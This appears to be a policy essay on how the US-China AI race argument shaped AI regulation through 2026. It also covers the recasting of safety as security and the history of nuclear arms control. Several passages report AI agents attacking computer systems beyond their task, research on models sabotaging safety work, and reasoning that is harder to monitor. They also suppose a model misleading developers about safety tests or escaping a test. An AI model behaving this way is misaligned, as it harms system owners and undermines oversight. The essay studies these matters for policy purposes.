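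Another critique, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, questions whether China is a threat to other countries. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, and notes Amodei's admission that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from their government's AI. The critic is right that a government that represses its own people won't necessarily be aggressive abroad. But governments plan their defence around a rival's capabilities as well as its apparent intentions.

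Even if the advocates are right about all of this, they haven't shown that the United States should give up safety rules to keep its lead. It could also protect that lead by guarding its models against theft or limiting chip exports. A legislator who accepts their case still has to ask whether dropping a 60-day test is a good way to gain time.

### From China's 2017 plan to the fight over state laws

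American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. At first, people mostly used these fears to ask for money. According to Transformer, Altman told U.S. intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

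Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument against regulation in April 2018, when the Senate called him to testify because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Congress did not break up the company or pass a general privacy law that year, though it might well have done nothing anyway.

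In 2024, opponents used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated reason was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used for anything risky. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety practices.

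President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 can't have been the reason for the decision, since Republicans had promised to repeal the order in their 2024 platform.

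That March, companies advised the White House on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave it as a reason for every policy it proposed, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic also wrote about American dominance, but wanted the government to be able to assess powerful systems quickly.

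Senator Cruz made his remark about outracing China when he announced the May 2025 hearing, which he called "Winning the AI Race". Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that the country would lose to China without the ban. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted with the majority.

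The White House had more success with measures that didn't need a vote. Later that month, it published the Action Plan at a summit with the same title as Cruz's hearing. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* lists more than 90 federal actions in it. The plan discouraged states from regulating AI, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration also proposed a federal law that would override those state laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists it as not enacted.

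Members of Congress then tried combining an override of state laws with safety rules. A June 2026 draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

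By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In 2025, supporters of an override had offered no federal safety rules in exchange. They seem to have learned that warnings about China alone would not win enough votes.

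### The 2026 dispute over pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei took up the idea on September 12 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

He had told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. In the new essay, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

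Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said the United States would not lose its lead because of a coordinated slowdown.

Amodei accepted that the lead matters, but denied that slowing down has to mean losing it. His plan is weakest between its second and third steps, when American companies would have slowed down and Chinese companies might not have. He also wanted the United States to maintain its export controls, which would help only if a shortage of chips slowed China at least as much as the agreement slowed American companies.

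*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Trump did not, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes his reply to reporters: "We're leading China in AI". He said he wanted to keep it that way and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

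Sacks instead accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or trying to get rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. This accusation is hard to reconcile with Trump's complaint, since the same rules can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them.

Sacks also said he would support a company that chose to slow down because its unreleased models were frightening, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If slowing down would hand the lead to China, a voluntary slowdown should worry him too. One cautious company might not hold back a whole country, but the leaders of nearly all the top American developers had just said they wanted to slow down. His objection therefore seems to have been mostly about who would make the rules.

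The administration had itself delayed American models a few months earlier, in June, when it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks. It feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Officials were evidently willing to lose some time when they thought a danger was immediate and the decision was theirs.

The White House accord of September 29 asked for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

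That same month, Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but planning one suggests that the administration thought some cooperation with China on AI safety was possible, even though Trump had just written that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were tired of the companies' warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability. Amodei nevertheless published a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation that called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI could improve itself or advance overall. He still opposed a complete halt, writing that "we must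 not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei's plan included making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that he also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases, and that Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. However, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

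Congress had passed none of these limits by early December. The midterm elections may matter more than either essay, because Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). A safety bill is now more likely to reach a vote, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### Whether the argument changed minds

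Much of this record looks like people using China to justify positions they already held. Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order is the clearest case, because he promised to do it before the release of the Chinese model that supposedly justified it. The size of the American lead also made little difference to the conclusion. When DeepSeek seemed to have caught up, Sacks said it showed the country needed fewer rules, and when Trump thought the United States was well ahead, he said it must not slow down. Both arguments could be right, but we would expect someone who cared mainly about the lead to be more willing to give up some of it when it was large.

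People have also used the same race to justify opposite policies. Biden officials believed that whoever built AGI first might dominate permanently, so they restricted China's access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close and wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible.

The best evidence that the race framing influences decision-makers comes from people whose other views would incline them against it. Democrats generally prefer more regulation, but Cantwell and other leading Democrats have adopted the goal of beating China, and many now defend safety rules as good for American leadership. However, they may have changed their arguments more than their votes.

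Amodei changed his mind in 2026 for different reasons, citing faster progress and an alarming incident while still describing China as a rival. Similarly, local officials' support for regulation rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared.

The argument also appears successful partly because most bills in Congress fail, so anyone who argues against a safety rule will usually seem to have won. When the argument's supporters needed a majority to override state laws, they lost by 98 votes, and the campaign against SB 1047 did not stop the California legislature from passing it. The argument may have worked better as a case for military spending. Companies such as Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though military planners had their own reasons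 to want AI.

### Money, party and conviction

Many of the race argument's promoters would profit if legislators accepted it. In 2025, the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the AI race, according to Transformer. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

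A second group worried more about AGI and global catastrophe. It included the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which both received money from Open Philanthropy. The article discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder.

Companies that ask for safety rules have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company can't withstand more competition unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Some supporters of regulation also suspect these companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong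 Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Whether regulation would protect Anthropic depends on the rule. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they could help established companies. But a 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model to build the next one would probably do the most harm to the company whose models are best at AI research. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although a reputation for caution may be valuable to a company about to sell shares.

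Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed AI risks as overblown, and the company opposes the export controls that would slow China down. Someone whose main fear was a Chinese lead would probably support those controls, so Nvidia's interest in selling chips explains its position better than the race argument does. There may also be a strategic reason for the position, since Sacks argues that Chinese AI should depend on American chips instead of Chinese ones, but Nvidia would profit from that policy too.

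Party loyalty could produce the same positions without any payments. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Some Republicans may cite China mainly because Trump does. But party loyalty has limits, since almost every Republican senator voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, and Hawley has pressed for mandatory testing.

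These motives would lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If Anthropic fell behind its competitors and still supported the same limits, the charge of regulatory capture would look much weaker. If Trump endorsed mandatory testing and Republicans who had cited China followed him within weeks, party loyalty would be the likely explanation, because nothing about China would have changed.

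Congress could also check directly whether members sincerely believe the China argument by writing an AI testing bill that would take effect only once China had adopted an equivalent rule. A member who opposes testing only because China won't slow down should be willing to vote for it. If she votes against it, she either has another reason for opposing testing or doubts that anyone could tell whether China was complying.

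## Safety arguments restated as security arguments

A senator who refuses to slow American AI because China won't wait may still vote to keep an American model away from Chinese hackers. Some advocates therefore keep a safety measure but change its stated purpose. They can present a test of a powerful model as protection against accidents, or as a way to find out whether the model would help somebody attack a bank or make a nerve agent, and the test delays the developer by the same number of weeks in both cases.

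In the earlier example, the invented senator's attitude to a 60-day test was −0.4 after the arms-race speech. If the bill's sponsors convinced her that the test's security check would stop most foreign spies, and she raised the value she gives to protection from theft from +3 to +5, her attitude would rise to +0.2. After the race speech, the same argument would only raise it from −2.0 to −1.8. Restating a safety argument as a security argument should therefore work best on people who already fear an enemy, and much less well on people who mainly want to finish first.

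### The chip controls of October 2022

The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The official reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), were that China was using such technology to produce weapons of mass destruction, to make its military decisions faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses. They did not include accidents or AI escaping human control.

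Some of the people who worked on the controls had worried about those dangers. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, traces much of the work to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. Fear that China would build AGI first was also a motive, but by the same account it grew much stronger after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls. A national security commission had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Matheny's background shows that a person with safety concerns could support the controls, but it is weak evidence that officials presented a safety policy as a military one.

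The stated purpose matters when somebody later wants to change the policy. If the stated purpose of the controls is American power, Sacks's wish to keep Chinese AI dependent on American chips is a direct argument for loosening the controls. A supporter who privately valued them because they slowed AI development would have no official text to cite in reply.

### What the renamed institutes were told to study

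Vice President Vance opened his Paris speech on February 11, 2025 by rejecting the word "safety". Shivaram (2025) quotes him as saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) reports that he added that not all safety concerns "go out the window". He also promised to stop hostile governments from weaponizing AI, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. An official following Vance's lead would therefore have had good reason to describe a danger as a foreign threat.

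Three days after Vance's speech, at a security conference in Munich, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The speech was probably not the main cause, since Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team and a partnership with the Home Office, which must have taken longer than three days to arrange.

Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work didn't centre on deciding what counts as bias. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), contradicts him on bias. It lists four priorities for testing: abilities that could help people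 do harm, effects on society (explicitly including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

The Munich announcement does not mention loss of control, but Kyle raised it in his statement to Parliament. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records his warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country could not safely ignore this.

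The American institute originally held that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", which a May 2024 release by the U.S. Department of Commerce listed as its first principle. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which sets out the new mandate, uses the word "safety" only in the old name. The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rivals' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

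The table compares these mandates with President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity.

| Risk | UK, 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 | US order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included | Main subject |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included | Included | Absent |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Absent | Absent |
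| Loss of control | Included | Absent at first, then included | Absent | Absent |
| Foreign AI systems | Not singled out | Same tests for models from all countries | Backdoors and foreign influence | Only theft by adversaries |

Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a disguise for censorship and regulation, yet he kept the kinds of testing that national security can justify. The words "such as" would also have let the center study other risks, but "demonstrable" made it easy for opponents of research on loss of control to object that the worst cases had not happened.

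Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute was continuing its core mission under a new name. Both seem partly right, since the institute kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks, but its purpose now included promoting American AI.

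A second renaming shows that a government can change its terminology without changing a center's job. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term may cause confusion, because if the government calls every chatbot superintelligent, a warning about AI far more capable than people becomes harder to express.

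### Mythos and the return of testing

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

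This is a useful test case because officials had heard general warnings about AI for years, but this danger was new and specific. If demonstrations persuade officials more than warnings do, we would expect the Trump administration to have become more willing to test models after April.

On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course, Increasing Oversight of AI* names Mythos as a reason for the change, but adds that the approaching midterm elections may have played a part.

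Calling this a "reversal" overstates the change. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Earlier warnings had therefore been enough for two companies to accept voluntary tests. Mythos may explain why the other large developers joined them, and why an administration that had mocked safety wanted them to join.

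Trump's order followed on June 2. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of prior debate between officials worried about cyberattacks and those who wanted to avoid burdening developers. The order doesn't mention Mythos, but the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) lists an article about the model in its references.

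Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

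All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence. An earlier draft had a 90-day review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials who worried about cyberattacks got their test, but officials concerned about delay seem to have got most of the terms they wanted.

Within weeks, the administration went much further than its order by banning Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, reporter Amrith Ramkumar called it the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off a model it considered unsafe for the public. Trump's officials had promised not to require permission before release, but they were evidently willing to ban a model once it was out.

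The officials' distrust of Anthropic makes the episode stronger evidence. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, partly out of hostility to the company, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Officials who disliked Anthropic still acted on the danger, probably because they didn't have to take the company's word for it. By early May, the AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end, the second model to do so.

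Mythos seems to have led officials to accept measures they had not accepted after abstract warnings. But it changed their beliefs about hacking, which they already regarded as a national security danger. An equally clear demonstration that AI discriminates against job applicants would probably not have brought in the NSA. Because Mythos combined a demonstration with a security label, this case can't separate their effects.

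### A security argument against a rival's models

Officials can also use security arguments to restrict a rival's products without asking anything of their own developers. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that they found American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, adopting these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

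There is a reasonable case for a rule based on where a model comes from. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers need not send any data to China, but the model could still contain a backdoor, and testers might not find it. If tests are unreliable, it matters who made the model. But such a rule does not address a backdoor in an American model. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle took the opposite position, that the UK should scrutinise all models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin".

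The recommendations would also help American developers, who would gain customers at a competitor's expense. The risk may still be real, but this benefit makes support for the report a poor guide to whether its authors would accept a 60-day test for an American model.

Members of both parties have shown the same interest in exposing flaws in Chinese AI. When the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praises the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. The full title of the accompanying release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), gives America's "competitive edge" as the reason. In August, Khanna (2026) complained for the Democrats,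 in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, that the center no longer published its findings on content manipulation in Chinese models.

Public evaluations of Chinese models continued. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 among its publications. The Chinese company Z.ai released those models in June and August, after the reported order to stop publishing. Budd's argument for openness may have been well chosen, because publishing a flaw in a rival's model has a political value that publishing one in an American model lacks.

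### What advocates gain and give up

The clearest gain from the security framing is that Britain's AI Security Institute kept its experts. The institute says that by late 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. A government that wanted to cut "AI safety" would have found it much easier to close if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute. Security wording may also attract some Republican voters, though the polling evidence for this is weak.

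The risks that fit the new purpose badly were dropped first. Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, such as one that funds technical solutions to discrimination. This is a fair answer if those programmes can examine the same models. But the institute's early access is hard to replace, and a team that sees a model only after release can't warn anyone beforehand.

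Treating AI safety as a security matter can also hide dangers the government itself creates. An official who thinks of AI as something enemies misuse may pay too little attention to the risks of his own army relying on it. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, arguing that advanced AI models have weaknesses that make them risky to use in national security work.

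The evidence on secrecy differs between the two countries. American testing moved towards the intelligence agencies in 2026. The June order gave the NSA the key decision, made its test classified, and required only that NIST be consulted. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of his new AI task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

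Advocates can reply that some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker. The British government argued similarly in 2023, when its institute still had "safety" in its name, that only governments could run some tests because these required very sensitive knowledge. But the institute has continued to publish results on hacking under its new name, so calling the work security doesn't automatically make it secret. Secrecy depends on which agency gets the work, and on whether outsiders can learn enough about the results to challenge a decision.

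Cooperation with China is harder to protect. In 2023 the British government called advanced AI a challenge "posed to all of humanity" and promised to make the institute's work available to the world. In 2025, Kyle spoke of keeping the country safe and sharing research with allies. The referent object, securitization theory's term for what is to be protected, had narrowed from humanity to the country. The American mandate went further and made "U.S. dominance of international AI standards" a goal.

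This language can make even talking to Chinese experts look suspicious. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet Bessent was reportedly also leading preparations for possible talks with China on AI. Governments that see each other as threats can still cooperate to avoid accidents, but they will struggle to agree on a common test if each keeps its own tests classified.

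### Whether loss of control returned in 2026

Britain's institute never really stopped working on loss of control. Its research areas in 2026 include whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can control systems that don't, and whether a system could copy itself or evade control. In April it published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which it published in December, reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee. The founding mandate survived because staff continued the work and Kyle had defended it in Parliament.

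The American record is mixed. Trump's June order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including through AI agents. This assumes that somebody gave the agent a criminal purpose, but nobody had done so when OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. The order's test similarly measures how well a model can hack, but not whether it would do so without instructions. The 2023 British document covered both the "abilities and tendencies" that could lead to loss of control.

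Hawley and Blumenthal cited hacking by AI agents when they pressed for a vote on their testing bill in September, so at least some members of Congress had connected the two dangers. The American center has also begun to address incidents that happen before release. NIST's list of publications includes recommended practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, when an agent might escape from a test. However, the center's mandate still leaves out loss of control.

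Loss of control seems to have regained attention mainly because it took the form of hacking, which officials already knew how to treat as a threat. This helps safety advocates when an uncontrolled AI breaks into computer systems. A model that misled its developers about its safety tests, without attacking anybody, could be more dangerous in the long run but would be much harder to present as a security incident.

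## The nuclear arms race: how the argument from rivalry gained and lost force

Hacking by AI agents led some American officials to take loss of control more seriously in 2026, but nobody knows how long the change will last. The nuclear arms race offers a longer record. Over four decades, American leaders repeatedly had to choose between staying ahead of the Soviet Union and accepting limits on nuclear weapons, and they did not always choose the same way.

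### Four possible causes

The political scientist John Kingdon's work helps explain why an old issue can suddenly look different to decision-makers. He argued in 1984 that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently, and that policy can change when they come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a major event, which Kingdon called a focusing event, can make the public see something as a problem.

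In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) asked how powerful industries lose their hold. In 1955, Americans expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later they were convinced it was dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones argue that such a loss can happen when public understanding changes, when government institutions change their jurisdictions and when opponents find new ways to challenge the industry.

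The two theories suggest four causes to look for when an argument from rivalry gains or loses force.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Focusing event | People describe the problem differently soon after something sudden and visible |
| New evidence | Those who see the evidence change their minds before those who don't |
| New policy venue | An old argument succeeds once a different institution hears it |
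| Changed interests | Powerful people change sides when their own stakes change, even without new facts |

These causes often occur together, since an event can also supply evidence. Cairney (2011) adds in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that an event may start a process that continues for years, so a sudden policy change need not come from a single event.

### The failure of international control in 1946

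*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of more than 500 opinion surveys, reports that scientists and officials tried five times to interest political leaders in controlling atomic weapons before they succeeded. In 1944, for example, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Moscow before an arms race began. The bomb was still secret, so voters could not put pressure on leaders. Hiroshima helped the case for cooperation by making the bomb public. Graham finds that public opinion and British diplomacy then pushed a reluctant Truman administration into negotiations.

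A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the State Department's plan, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of it. The financier Bernard Baruch changed the plan before he presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko responded with a Soviet proposal five days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the three proposals.

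| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up a UN authority, then transfer American bombs and plants to it in phases | Survey Soviet resources | Ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| Who runs dangerous activities | The UN authority, which also owns all uranium mines | The UN authority, but private companies mine and refine | National governments, with two UN committees |
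| If a country cheats | Plants spread across countries keep any one from gaining too much | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under national law, and the veto stays |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information while the United States still had its bombs and could withdraw. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody had shown that inspections worked. In late December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

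A second focusing event strengthened the argument from rivalry in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies in Canada and the United States had sought atomic secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a major drop in support for international control among the public and the elite after the reports. They add that the source of the story may have been General Leslie Groves, the former head of the Manhattan Project, or somebody in the FBI or the Justice Department. If so, people who already distrusted cooperation helped bring the event about.

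The spy story's effect on opinion also can't be separated from that of other news. Within a few weeks, the diplomat George Kennan sent his telegram on Soviet expansionism, Moscow missed a deadline over Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. In the polls Graham collected, the share of Americans who expected the Soviet Union to cooperate averaged 48 percent in the last three years of the war, 37 percent from October 1945 to the end of 1946, and 22 percent from 1947 to 1949. These averages show that trust fell steadily, but they don't show which events caused the decline.

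Secrecy limited the effect of evidence that could have weakened the argument from rivalry. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. An official who expected the American monopoly to end that soon would have had less reason to protect it. Groves, however, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years. Zaidi and Dafoe find that his forecast carried more weight because everyone assumed he had the best secret information, and secrecy rules kept those who disagreed from challenging him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

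### What Americans thought of the bomb

The public made the same mistake. In September 1945, about 70 percent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it. Eberhart (1947) reported the same combination in long interviews from the following summer. Most people understood UN control to mean giving the secret away, and they overwhelmingly opposed it.

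Eberhart's interviews also show that people can believe in a danger without giving it much attention. Ninety-eight percent of people had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power, yet half said they were not at all worried. Only one in seven of the unworried said this was because they thought the bomb was no threat. Most of the others said that worrying was useless, or that it was the government's job.

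Public opinion still left room for an agreement. Graham finds that large majorities wanted negotiations and international inspection, and that early in 1946 a majority was willing to stop making bombs and destroy the existing ones as part of international control. But the same people opposed almost any proposal that a pollster described as sharing the secret. Opponents of international control understood this much better than the scientists who campaigned for it. Baruch, who had little hope of a deal, told a colleague they must continue "until the people generally come to the opinion we have".

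### Whether a different American argument would have mattered

Stalin's interests may have made an agreement impossible whatever Americans thought. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes the cables Stalin exchanged with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it did not mention international control. He suggested adding a demand for special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

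Holloway reads this as careful management of the Soviet image, not as evidence that Stalin wanted a deal. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. That seems right for the second half of 1946, when both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. It is less certain for 1944, when Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before the United States had used the bomb, because no document can show how Stalin would have answered.

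Sears counted 1946 as a macrosecuritization failure. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on his work to explain why states adopted nuclear weapons and still have them. One of its two explanations is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before people agree on how dangerous it is. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armed forces and alliances depended on the bomb, and giving it up had become much harder.

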